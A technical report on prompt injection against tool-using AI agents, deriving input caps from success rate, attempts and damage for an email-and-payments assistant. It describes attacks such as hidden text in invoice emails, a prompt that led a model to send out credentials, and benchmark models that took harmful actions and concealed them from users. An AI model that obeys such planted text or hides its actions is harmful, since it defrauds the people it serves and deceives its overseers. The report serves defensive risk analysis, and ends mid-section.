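# Sandboxing and input limits for tool-using language models: sizing limits to the damage one malicious input can do

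## How untrusted text reaches a model that can act, and where limits can be placed

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) and appending it. On its own it can only produce text. Developers make it useful for office work and programming by connecting it to tools, which are ordinary software functions that search the web, read a mailbox, edit files or move money. An agent is a language model running in a loop in which it calls tools, receives the results and selects its next action.

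Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers. A web page or an incoming email can contain text written to steer the model, and models sometimes follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. No known training method fully prevents it, so developers also try to limit the damage. They restrict what the agent can reach using permission rules and sandboxes (isolated environments that open only the files, network addresses and system functions a program needs). They can also cap how much outside text the agent processes. Sandboxes and permission rules are widely used and extensively tested, but sizing input caps to the damage one malicious message could do is mostly a proposal.

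### The agent loop

The model never touches a mailbox or a bank account itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes a division of labour in which the model emits a structured request and other software carries it out. One round goes like this:

1. The application sends the model the user's request, along with a description of each available tool.
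2. The model responds with a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments, such as a payee and an amount.
3. The application runs the operation.
4. The application sends the model the original request again, now followed by the tool call and its result.
5. The model either makes another tool call, which restarts the cycle at step 3, or writes a final answer.

Outside text enters at step 4. Anthropic's interface returns the result of a tool call in a message with the user role. In OpenAI's equivalent guide for the GPT models, *Function calling*, the application returns the result as a string in any format the developer chooses, and the model interprets it. The tool descriptions go into the system message, which holds the developer's instructions. After one round, the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email are all in the same sequence of tokens. *The Landscape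 of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 78 papers, classifies prompts from the developer and the user as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and retrieval databases and training data as somewhere between. The agent keeps the prompts, retrieved passages and tool results in a single memory, with only textual separators between them.

Harm happens at step 3, the only step with an effect outside the conversation. Ordinary software carries out this step, and it can be programmed to block actions. A program that checks every action before it takes effect is called a reference monitor, and most of the well-tested limits on agents are some version of one.

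### Instructions and data in one stream

Engineers have fixed the same weakness in older technologies. Telephone networks once carried switching signals on the voice channel, so a caller who whistled the right tone could command the switch. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recounts how phone companies fixed this in the 1980s by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Databases were similarly vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Parameterised queries fixed this because they stop the database engine from interpreting the contents of the form as a command.

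A language model has no separate channel for commands. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C writes that a database treats instructions and data as different kinds of thing, whereas a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

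*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise an inbox, and one of the emails tells the reader to forward all files to an outside address. Both instructions are English imperatives in the same input, and the agent may act on the second. This is indirect prompt injection, which *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) defines as an attack in which the attacker never interacts with the model but plants text in something the agent will retrieve during its normal task. In direct prompt injection, the hostile text arrives through the user's own channel, and the attacker is usually, but not always, the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and persuaded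 the employee to run it. The prompt looked like routine setup work but included a step that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server.

Some hostile text contains no instructions. Qu and colleagues give the example of a submitted paper that biases an AI reviewer by praising itself as the best work in its field. The reviewer doesn't mistake the praise for a command, but it has to read the paper to do its job. A forged invoice that looks convincing works the same way. A filter that searches for hidden commands would miss both because neither contains any.

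The usual remedy is to label each part of the input with a role (system, user, tool output) and train the model to give tool output no authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how these labels affect models internally. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activations, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied it to text that was written the way users write but carried the tool label. In three of the models, the classifier scored this text between 79% and 88% as user text and at most 18% as tool output, so the label did not govern how those models represented the text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this role confusion was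 lowest and 70% where it was highest.

Outsiders cannot run a classifier of this kind on the leading commercial models because it needs access to a model's internals. Those models could in principle keep roles apart better, but there is little sign that they do so reliably. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) still lists the separation of instructions from data as an open problem, and rates delimiters, role labels and written warnings as good practice that creates no hard security boundary. Boero interviewed five security experts for *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* (October 2026) and reported that even the best models cannot yet fend off the attack.

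It may be possible to make a system safe even if the model inside it cannot be. In *Recommendations to help mitigate prompt injection*, the programmer Willison (2023) advised developers to assume that anyone who gets text into the system can trigger any action available to the model, and to design the system so that a successful attack does limited damage. A year later, it was still an open question whether secure systems can be built around non-robust models. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) included it among the more than 200 open problems in their survey, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, and also asked whether efficient adaptive attacks (attacks adjusted to the defence they face) could break such systems. They mentioned filtering inputs and outputs as candidate methods. They also mentioned splitting the model in two so that the part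 that plans never reads outside text, but found it unclear how well that would work or how much it would reduce performance.

By the end of 2025, David C was describing the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. This flaw can normally be fixed, but David C argues that it has no fix in a language model. He therefore advises designers to rely on safeguards outside the model, and to consider dropping the application if the remaining risk is too high.

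### An assistant that reads the mail and pays the bills

Suppose a small firm lets an assistant read every incoming email, send replies, and pay invoices from the firm's account. The owner has told it to answer routine questions and pay what is due. This example uses invented figures of 100 outside emails each working day and $100,000 in the account.

Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes a campaign that the email security company Sublime Security observed on October 22, 2026. The emails, mostly addressed to financial controllers, carried invoices of around $88,000 in the name of a cybersecurity company, with forged reply chains and a 10% discount about to expire. The visible content was ordinary invoice fraud, but the emails also contained text, hidden from human readers, addressed to any AI agent that might be processing the mailbox. Earlier that month, Mascellino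 (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, had reported a similar find by another security company, Barracuda. These reports are good evidence that attackers are trying to manipulate AI agents, but they don't show how often an agent would pay.

Small firms are a natural target even when no AI is involved. According to Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox*, Australia's cyber security agency says this is because they often approve payments and changes of bank details on trust and by email, with no independent check.

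David C passes on a suggestion from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This would solve the problem, because a stranger cannot pay money out of the firm's account, so an assistant reading a stranger's email could not do so either. But it would also stop the assistant from doing its job of paying invoices, which come from strangers, or at least from people whose emails a stranger can imitate. A firm that wants to keep this automation therefore cannot adopt the rule in full, and has to work out how much it could lose.

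### Success rate, number of tries, damage

Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. Where an attacker can write more than once, it helps to divide the likelihood again. That gives three quantities:

- the success rate per try, *p*: the probability that one malicious input makes the agent do what the attacker wants;
- the number of tries, *n*: how many malicious inputs the agent processes in a given period;
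- the damage per success, *D*: the loss one successful attack can cause, given what the agent can reach. Security writers call this reach the "blast radius".

In the simplest case, the expected loss over the period is *n* × *p* × *D*, and the operator can compare it with a tolerated loss, *L*.

The first of these is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on the attack as much as on the model. Anthropic reports that on one prompt injection benchmark, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time, while attackers allowed 100 adaptive attempts succeeded around 5–6% of the time. In the exercise with the emailed prompt, where the text came from a trusted employee, Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. An operator who has measured *p* against known attacks therefore knows rather little about *p* against the next one.

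The operator can't observe *n* directly either, since they would delete any emails they could identify as malicious. But they can count all emails, and capping that total also caps the number of malicious ones.

The operator has the most control over *D*. David C measures it as the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. For the small firm, that means the full $100,000, plus whatever an outsider could do by reading the mailbox and sending email in the firm's name. Anthropic observes that better models and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood of failure, while the potential damage grows as agents become more capable and people give them more access.

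Wang and colleagues sort defences by whether they act on the text, in the model or at execution. Sorting them by the quantity they reduce gives somewhat different groups.

| Limit | Where it acts | What it reduces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training, classifiers, marking of outside text | in the model or on its input | *p* |
| Input cap | before outside text reaches the model | *n* |
| Cap on tries by one attacker | before outside text reaches the model | *n*, and the chance to raise *p* by practice |
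| Cap on information passed to the planning model | between outside text and the plan | *p*, and the range of actions an attacker can specify |
| Human approval | before a tool call runs | *p*, if the person notices |
| Permission rules, spending caps | before a tool call runs | *D* |
| Sandboxes, network limits | around the running tool | *D* |

The rows overlap. If the firm removes the payment tool, both *p* for a fraudulent payment and *D* fall to zero. If it instead caps the assistant's payments at $500 a day, the model is still just as easy to fool, but the most it can pay out in a day drops from $100,000 to $500.

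### What "query cap" can mean

Three of the limits in the table could be called "query caps", but they work differently, and evidence for one does not apply to the others.

An input cap limits how many outside items the agent processes in a period or a task, perhaps 50 emails a day for the firm. Because it treats every sender alike, it doesn't require judging who is malicious, but it also makes honest customers wait. Agent software already has loosely similar limits. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) mentions a setting in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, that caps the length of the loop. Anthropic also limits the number of rounds for tools that run on its own servers, although the application can send the conversation back and let the model continue. Both settings count rounds, each of which can return one email or fifty, and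 neither depends on how much damage an attack could do.

Limiting how many attempts one attacker gets is meant to stop them from refining an attack by trial and error. David C expects that attackers will usually need to refine their attacks, and that failed tool calls may reveal them early. The operator can then block a sender after a few suspicious messages, but only if it knows that the messages come from the same person. That is feasible for a service with verified accounts but much harder for email, where a new address costs almost nothing. An attacker who can rent the same model may also test many versions privately before sending the firm a single email.

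The third kind of cap, called an influence budget, limits how many bits of information the planning part of the system may receive from outside text. Suppose one model reads each email and may report only which of eight categories it belongs to, while a second model, which never sees the email, decides what to do. Then each email passes at most three bits to the planner, however long or cleverly written it is. An attacker can't use those bits to dictate an account number or a new task, but may still be able to do harm, since a single bit is enough if it determines whether the firm pays a forged invoice.

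## Calculating a cap from the damage one input can do

A firm that wants to cap its assistant's mail can calculate the cap from the success rate per try (*p*), the damage per success (*D*) and the loss it is willing to accept in a day (*L*), rather than choose 50 emails a day because that sounds cautious.

There is no standard formula for calculating such a cap. The three caps below are original to this report and derived using only elementary probability, and nobody appears to have tried caps of this kind on a working agent. All three assume that every input is hostile, which is pessimistic on an ordinary day, but an attacker can send as many emails as they like.

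### Three caps for one mailbox

Suppose ordinary software stops the assistant from paying out more than $2,000 while handling any one email. *D* is then $2,000, if we ignore what an attacker could do with the firm's correspondence. Let *L* be $500 a day, and try two illustrative values of *p*, 0.5% and 8.5%. The next section covers measured rates.

One option is to limit the expected loss. A hostile email costs the firm *p* × *D* on average, which is $10 at the lower success rate. A day with *N* hostile emails costs *N* times as much, and this stays within *L* as long as

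*N* ≤ *L* / (*p* × *D*).

At *p* = 0.5%, each email costs $10 on average, so the cap is 500 / 10 = 50 emails a day. At 8.5%, the average cost is $170 and the cap drops to 2.

The $500 daily loss is an average. The firm would lose nothing on most days and $2,000 or more on the others. If it receives 50 hostile emails a day and each has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in a day is 22%, and the firm should expect about one success every four days.

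Some operators can't accept even one success. A clinic whose assistant can reach patient records might prefer to keep the probability of any success below some small value *a*. If the tries are independent, the chance that all *N* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the clinic needs 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* ≤ *a*. Taking logarithms gives

*N* ≤ ln(1 − *a*) / ln(1 − *p*).

With *a* = 5%, this cap is 10 emails at *p* = 0.5%. At *p* = 8.5% it is 0, because a single email carries more than a 5% risk. When *a* and *p* are both small, the cap is close to *a* / *p*. The formula doesn't contain *D*, so an operator can use it for harm that nobody knows how to quantify. The choice of period matters a great deal, because if an attack continues every day with a 5% daily chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 21 working days is 66%.

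Cryptographers already set limits this way. Authenticated encryption keeps a message secret and lets the receiver detect forgeries, but each use of a key gives an attacker a slightly better chance of breaking it. *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms* (Thomson and Wood, 2026) gives guidance on how much to use one key while keeping the attacker's advantage within a bound. In one case from an earlier draft, published by the internet standards body IETF, *v* forgery attempts on messages of at most *l* blocks give the attacker an advantage of *v* × 8*l* / 2^106. Keeping this below a chosen probability *a* requires *v* ≤ *a* × 2^106 / (8*l*), which again has the form *a* / *p*. For messages of 1,024 blocks and a one-in-a-trillion chance, the limit is about ten quadrillion attempts.

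The cryptographer's job is easier than the firm's for two reasons. The cryptographer can get the chance per attempt from a mathematical analysis of the cipher, whereas a firm can only estimate *p* by trying out attacks. The receiver can also count the attempts, whereas the firm can count only its total mail. The IRTF, the IETF's research counterpart, defines the number of attempts as failed decryptions plus one.

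Login systems show how a cap on attempts and a success rate per attempt can work together. Guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, requires these systems to limit failed attempts and recommends a list of forbidden passwords long enough that attackers are unlikely to guess a permitted one before they reach the limit. A much longer list adds little because the limit already stops the attacker. By the same logic, an operator with a tight input cap can tolerate a model that is somewhat easier to fool.

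The most cautious of the three caps assumes that every email succeeds. The loss is then *N* × *D*, so

*N* ≤ *L* / *D*.

For the firm, the worst-case cap is 500 / 2,000, or a quarter of an email, so the assistant cannot process any outside mail until the firm reduces *D*. If it lowers the limit per email to $50, the worst-case cap rises to 10.

| Cap on emails per day | *D* = $2,000, *p* = 0.5% | *D* = $2,000, *p* = 8.5% | *D* = $50, *p* = 0.5% | *D* = $50, *p* = 8.5% |
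| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss of at most $500 | 50 | 2 | 2,000 | 117 |
| At most a 5% chance of any success | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Worst-case loss of at most $500 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

At $50 per email, both expected-loss caps are higher than the 100 outside emails the firm receives in a day, so they would not delay ordinary mail. Reducing *D* therefore helps this firm more than adjusting *N*, although a person would then have to approve every invoice above $50. The later sections on sandboxes, network limits and action limits cover ways to reduce *D*.

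For payments alone, a daily spending limit of $500 would work as well as the worst-case cap. An input cap is more useful for harm that software can't easily add up, such as leaked documents or messages sent in the firm's name.

An attacker can also use the caps to work out how long an attack will take. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) measures how hard an injection is by the number of prompts an attacker needs, roughly 1/*p*. At *p* = 0.5% this is 200 emails, which give a 63% chance of at least one success. Sending them would take 4 days under a cap of 50 a day and 20 days under a cap of 10.

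### What happens when *p* is wrong

Suppose the firm tests its assistant with 100 hostile emails and none succeeds. The true value of *p* could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence), because a rate that low could plausibly produce no successes in 100 tests. Using 3% gives an expected-loss cap of 8 emails, whereas using zero would make the first two formulas set no limit. To justify using 0.5%, the firm would need about 600 tests without a success, and even then the estimate would only cover attacks like the ones it tested.

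Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured how inaccurate the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* can be. They studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse. For each of 159 harmful requests, they estimated *p* from 100 tries, then used the formula to predict how many requests would succeed at least once in 1,000 tries. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the prediction was off by 12 percentage points on average, and it was never too high. For example, an attack that randomly altered letters eventually worked on 93% of the requests, while the formula had predicted 77%. If a request fails all 100 tries, its estimated *p* is 0, so the formula predicts that it will never succeed, however many more tries are made.

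Their own method assumes that success rates vary across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1, and fits the curve to the small sample. This reduced the average error to 1.7 points. They can also run the calculation backwards to find the number of tries at which risk reaches a chosen level *τ*. If a fraction *s* of requests has succeeded after *n* tries, then

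*N* ≈ *n* × ((1 − *s*) / (1 − *τ*))^(1/*α*),

where *α* is a parameter of the fitted curve. For the letter-altering attack on one small open model, the method predicted that 466 tries would break 95% of the requests, and the true number was 484. This is the closest published equivalent to the cap on any success, with unequal success rates built in. But Feng and colleagues tested it at a 95% level of risk, and a firm choosing a cap cares about levels like 5%, where the approximation is weaker because *N* is small.

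Because some inputs are more likely to succeed than others, allowing more inputs also tends to raise the highest success rate among them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that each of many queries would draw out a harmful answer, and studied how the highest probability in a batch grew with batch size. The growth was regular enough to extrapolate from the ten most dangerous queries in a small sample. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

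For inputs with different success rates, Jones and colleagues write the chance of any success as 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), and one large *p* can dominate this product. If hostile emails arrived at random, a cap would help by reducing the number of tries and by making it less likely that the most dangerous email is among them. The second benefit disappears against a competent attacker, because someone who has found an especially effective text will send it first. Jones and colleagues simulated adversaries who do not adapt.

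### How long an attack runs

A daily cap does not help much if the attack goes on for weeks. Suppose instead that the assistant processes at most *R* emails an hour, and that somebody notices the attack and stops it after *T* hours. Then *R* × *T* hostile emails get through, and the expected loss from the whole attack is

*R* × *T* × *p* × *D*.

Here *L* must be the loss the firm will accept per attack. If it keeps *L* at $500 and detection takes 6 hours, it can allow 500 / (6 × 0.005 × 2,000) emails an hour, which rounds down to 8, for an expected loss of $480. At the same rate, an attack that starts on Friday evening and goes unnoticed for 60 hours would cost $4,800, so the firm might reasonably turn the assistant off at weekends.

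*T* may be much longer than an operator hopes. Anthropic warns that when hostile text makes an agent send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. The small firm would probably notice a missing payment when it reconciled its accounts, but it might learn of a leaked contract only after someone used it, or never.

The formula also assumes that each success needs a new email. Anthropic points out that when agents keep notes, settings or other files between sessions, hostile text saved there loads again at every start. One email could then cause harm every day until somebody cleaned the memory, without adding to the count of inputs. An operator should include this continuing harm in *D*, because a limit on *R* won't contain it.

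### When the same text works repeatedly

The $480 figure assumes that each of the 48 emails has a separate chance of success. If an attacker has found a text that works every time, 48 copies of it cost the firm 48 × $2,000 = $96,000, nearly everything in the account. The loss could also fall between these two figures, depending on what the attacker knows and when they learn it. The table shows four cases for the same 48 emails.

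| How the attacker uses 48 emails | Chance of any success | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 48 different texts, each with a separate 0.5% chance | 21% | $480 |
| 48 copies of one untested text that works always (a 0.5% chance) or never | 0.5% | $480 |
| Different texts until one works, then copies of that one | 21% | about $10,900 |
| 48 copies of a text the attacker knows will work | 100% | $96,000 |

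The two cases with an expected loss of $480 carry very different risks. Expected losses add up whether or not the tries are independent, so sending copies of one untested text doesn't change the expected loss. But it replaces a moderate chance of losing about $2,000 with a 1-in-200 chance of losing $96,000. A firm that looked only at the chance that at least one try succeeds would conclude that the copies were safer.

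Feng and colleagues derive both patterns for a chatbot that receives a mix of harmless and hostile prompts. If each hostile prompt pursues a newly chosen goal, the chance that all of them fail shrinks exponentially with their number. If the attacker keeps pursuing the same goal, that chance shrinks more slowly, as a power of the number of tries, because a long run of failures is evidence that the goal is hard to achieve.

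The cap depends most on whether the attacker can learn which texts work. An attacker who tries different texts and watches for the money to arrive can expect over twenty times as much as one who never repeats a success. If attackers can test texts beforehand on the same model, *p* for the emails they send may be close to 1, and the expected-loss formula *L* / (*p* × *D*) then approaches the worst-case formula *L* / *D*. The worst-case cap is therefore less extreme than it looks, because it is the expected-loss cap for a well-prepared attacker.

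A text that worked in an attacker's tests can fail against the firm, because an outsider may not know the firm's instructions to the assistant or what filters it uses, and a model's output varies from run to run. There is little evidence on how reliably a text can be reused, but in the exercise where an Anthropic employee ran a researcher's prompt, the same text worked 24 times out of 25. At that rate, 48 emails would cost the firm about $92,000. Text in a stranger's email may work less reliably, though, because the prompt in that exercise came through a trusted user.

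### What share of the mail is hostile

Most of a firm's mail is harmless. If a fraction *h* of it is hostile, the expected loss is *N* × *h* × *p* × *D*, and the cap becomes *L* / (*h* × *p* × *D*). With *h* = 1%, the firm could process 5,000 emails a day at *p* = 0.5%, or 294 at *p* = 8.5%. It receives 100 a day, so it needs no cap if *h* is 1%.

The attacker can change *h*. Past mail shows what share was hostile when nobody was trying hard, but one person with a script can send 10,000 emails in an afternoon. At *p* = 0.5%, about 50 of these would succeed and empty the $100,000 account. In Feng and colleagues' model of a mixed stream, when an attacker repeatedly pursues one goal in a long stream, the risk depends on the total number of prompts multiplied by the hostile share, so the risk can still change if an operator fixes only one of them.

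Treating every email as hostile removes this weakness, but a cap of 50 then leaves half of an ordinary day's 100 emails waiting for a person. If only one of those 100 is hostile, the firm's expected loss is $10 a day without a cap and $5 with one. Most of the cap's benefit comes on the rare day when somebody floods the mailbox.

A firm that mainly fears floods could set the cap slightly above its normal volume, such as at 120 emails. This would delay nothing on an ordinary day, and an all-hostile day would cost $1,200 on average at *p* = 0.5%, but the firm would have to accept a larger *L*. Under either cap, an attacker could easily delay customers' emails by using up the day's quota before they arrive. The section on capping messages, requests and tries covers enforcement and this side effect.

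### Estimating the damage

So far *D* has been a payment limit, which is easy to state, but for a real assistant it's the hardest number to obtain. The procedure below is a suggestion rather than an established method. It starts from David C's advice to imagine that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools.

An operator can begin by listing the worst an outsider could do with each tool, alone and in combination with the others. The firm's assistant can search the mailbox and send email, so an attacker could use the two together to ask for any document the firm has ever received. If the mailbox also receives password-reset links for other services, the list has to include those services too.

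The next step is to ask which losses the firm could undo. A bank may be able to recall a payment if someone reports it within hours, but nobody can recall a leaked contract. Anthropic observes that an agent with read-only access to a database can be deployed far more broadly than one that can write to a live system. Read-only access prevents the agent from corrupting or deleting records, but it doesn't reduce the loss if confidential records leak. The operator therefore needs to estimate separately how many people or clients the readable data concerns, what a leak would cost for each, and what legal or commercial consequences might follow.

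The calculation also needs a separate term for rare, very large losses. Suppose most successful attacks cost the firm $2,000, but one in a hundred also exposes a client's documents and leads to a $1 million claim. The average damage per success is then $2,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $12,000, and at *p* = 0.5% the expected-loss cap falls from 50 emails to 8. The firm would have to suffer hundreds of successful attacks before it could estimate that one-in-a-hundred chance from experience, so it has to rely on judgement for that figure.

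Experts find such judgements difficult. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity specialists to estimate how AI would change the risk from one type of attack, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. The specialists differed much more about quantities, including the number of attackers and the damage done, than about probabilities, which can't go above 1. Good data is also scarce, because victims often conceal attacks to protect their reputation, and ransoms and recovery costs vary widely from year to year.

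Murray and colleagues also calculated how much each factor contributed to the uncertainty in total risk. Across nine types of attack, all the factors contributed to a similar degree, which suggests that damage is not always the largest source of error. The expected-loss formula gives *p* and *D* equal weight, so if either is ten times too low, the cap is ten times too high.

In practice, an estimate of *D* is still harder to trust than an estimate of *p*, because the firm can test *p* by sending its own assistant hundreds of hostile emails overnight, but it can't stage a hundred data breaches to see what they cost. If the firm distrusts its estimate of *p*, it can use the worst-case cap, which doesn't depend on *p* and can be wrong only if *D* is wrong or *L* is badly chosen. The cap on the chance of any success doesn't depend on *D*, but it doesn't limit how much a success costs. To limit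 the loss itself, the firm has to estimate *D* or set it by restricting what the assistant can reach.

### Published models that connect attacks to harm

The multiplication behind the expected-loss cap is standard in risk analysis. Murray and colleagues estimate annual harm by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. In one calculation, 10 attackers make 200 attempts each, 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $0.8 million in damage, which totals about $102 million a year. The firm merges the first two factors into a single count of attempts because it can't tell from a mailbox whether they come from ten attackers or one persistent attacker.

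Murray and colleagues wanted to find out how much AI increases the risk of cyberattacks, and they use the model to predict harm from a given number of attempts. To set a cap, an operator has to solve the same equation for *N*, the number of attempts that keeps the harm within a limit. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage. The operator's result is subject to the same uncertainty, and the operator probably has less expertise to draw on.

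Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, come closer to basing a limit on potential harm. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk from a system stays below a stated level. Theirs concerns a hypothetical company whose chatbot could help a novice cause large-scale harm, such as by making a dangerous pathogen. The threat is a malicious user rather than an outsider's email, but the company must similarly decide how difficult an attack has to be for the remaining risk to be acceptable.

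They calculate the annual risk as

*A* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *A* is the number of attempts in a year and *D* is the damage per success. The integral is the average probability of success. It combines *p*(*t*), the chance that a person succeeds after spending time *t*, with *f*(*t*), which describes how much time people are willing to spend. Safeguards reduce the risk by making each attempt slower. Suppose a novice needs answers to 60 questions and could ask 2 a day without any obstacles, which would take 30 days. If evading the safeguards for those 60 questions adds 45 days, the novice needs 75 days to reach the same chance of success, and many would give up before then.

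To measure the added time, the company pays skilled testers to get past the safeguards. When testers are caught, the company adds the delay a ban would have caused to their recorded time instead of banning their accounts. A separate group of testers works out how long that delay should be. The company can then estimate annual harm, compare it with its threshold before release, and keep updating the estimate afterwards.

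Clymer and colleagues also ask how quickly the company must respond if its safeguards suddenly fail. They simulated the release of a universal jailbreak, a method that gets the model to answer any request it is meant to refuse. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a company that could fix the problem or restrict access within one month would act in time. The same reasoning applies to *R* × *T* × *p* × *D*, where a slower attack leaves more time to detect it.

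However, the three months depend on the kind of harm being modelled, in which an attempt means more than two weeks of work. A hostile email can do its damage in the seconds the assistant takes to read it and make a payment. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and say that such a case is hard to make where a few requests can cause significant harm. They leave fast-moving threats as an open question. They also assume that attempts are independent, but an attacker who finds an email that works can send it again. The arithmetic looks the same for the mailbox, but the mailbox doesn't meet the conditions under which they would defend their argument.

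The nearest published scheme for agents, *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), assigns a risk to each access, adds up these risks while a task is running, and compares the total with a threshold. The idea comes from a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues argue that checking actions one at a time misses some attacks. For example, a hostile log entry might cause an agent to restart a service so often that it stays offline, even though each restart is permitted.

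The system enforces two kinds of limit. Some come from the user's request, such as a maximum of $200 per transfer or three emails in total, and the software blocks any call that would break them. Others are based on earlier attack-free runs of similar tasks. The system records the number of tool calls in those runs, the number of calls that change something or contact a third party, and the amount of text processed. By default, it sets each threshold at the 95th percentile. When a run would exceed a threshold, the monitor holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises the threshold by half, so an agent that persists can continue past the original limit.

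On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, attacks against an unprotected agent succeeded 53.7% of the time. Limits on single actions, taken from the user's request, reduced this to 22.4%, and adding limits on totals reduced it to 9.1%, which supports counting across a whole task. It is less clear how much the thresholds from past behaviour help. Du and colleagues added them after a list of permitted tools had already reduced the rate to 5.9%. The thresholds lowered it to 1.4%, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 63.6% to 57.3%. In the telecoms part of another benchmark, the thresholds made no difference to the success rate. Moving them from the 95th percentile to the 80th, or to the highest value on record, also had little effect.

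All these thresholds measure how unusual a run is, and none depends on what a successful attack would cost. If the firm's assistant normally reads 100 emails a day, a threshold based on past behaviour would be about 100 whether the assistant could pay out $50 or $2,000 per email. The expected-loss cap at *p* = 8.5% would be 117 emails at $50 each and 2 at $2,000.

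## How often attacks succeed, and how repeated tries raise the odds

The firm's caps use two success rates, 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were the lowest and highest rates among 13 models in a public competition that the security company Gray Swan held to test AI agents. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2% of the time (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*).

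The firm can't determine *p* for its own assistant from either figure. Attacks on the same model can succeed ten times as often in one test as in another, and an attacker who has practised may succeed much more often than in either test.

### What the competition counted

Each of the 41 scenarios placed a model partway through a task, such as sorting email, fixing code or operating a booking website. The participant wrote text for one place that an outsider could plausibly control, and the model then took its next turn, which could include several tool calls. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the participant must write a marketing email that makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

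An attempt counted as a success only if the model took the harmful action and its final answer didn't reveal it to the user. This undercounts the firm's losses, because a fraudulent payment costs the same whether or not the assistant mentions it (although a quick warning might let the bank recall the money). Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those. Opus 4.5 concealed the action only 24% of the time, so its 0.5% attack success rate implies that it took the action in about 2% of attempts. With *p* at 2%, the firm's expected-loss cap drops from 50 emails a day to 12.

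In other respects the competition favoured the attacker. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew which tool call they had to trigger, while a stranger writing to the firm would have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on what an attacker can achieve in a single turn. The access they gave participants supports that description, but the rates are averages over every attempt, including those of beginners and the early failures of people who later succeeded, so a skilled attacker could exceed them.

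Success rates also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, despite about 12,000 attempts, but succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. If the attempts on Opus 4.5 were spread evenly across scenarios, about 1.4% of those in the 13 vulnerable scenarios succeeded.

For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. For some models, the success rate rose after several thousand attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective approach and started reusing it. There was no sign that they were running out of attacks that worked.

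### From one try to a hundred

Anthropic's attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.7, about 0.1% on one try and 5–6% after 100 adaptive tries, also come from a Gray Swan benchmark. If each try had an independent 0.1% chance of success, at least one of 100 would succeed 1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5% of the time. The measured rate is lower, which is surprising because an attacker who learns from failures should do better than one who tries at random.

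Rounding could explain the whole gap. A true rate of 0.06% rounds to 0.1%, and 100 independent tries at 0.06% give 5.8%.

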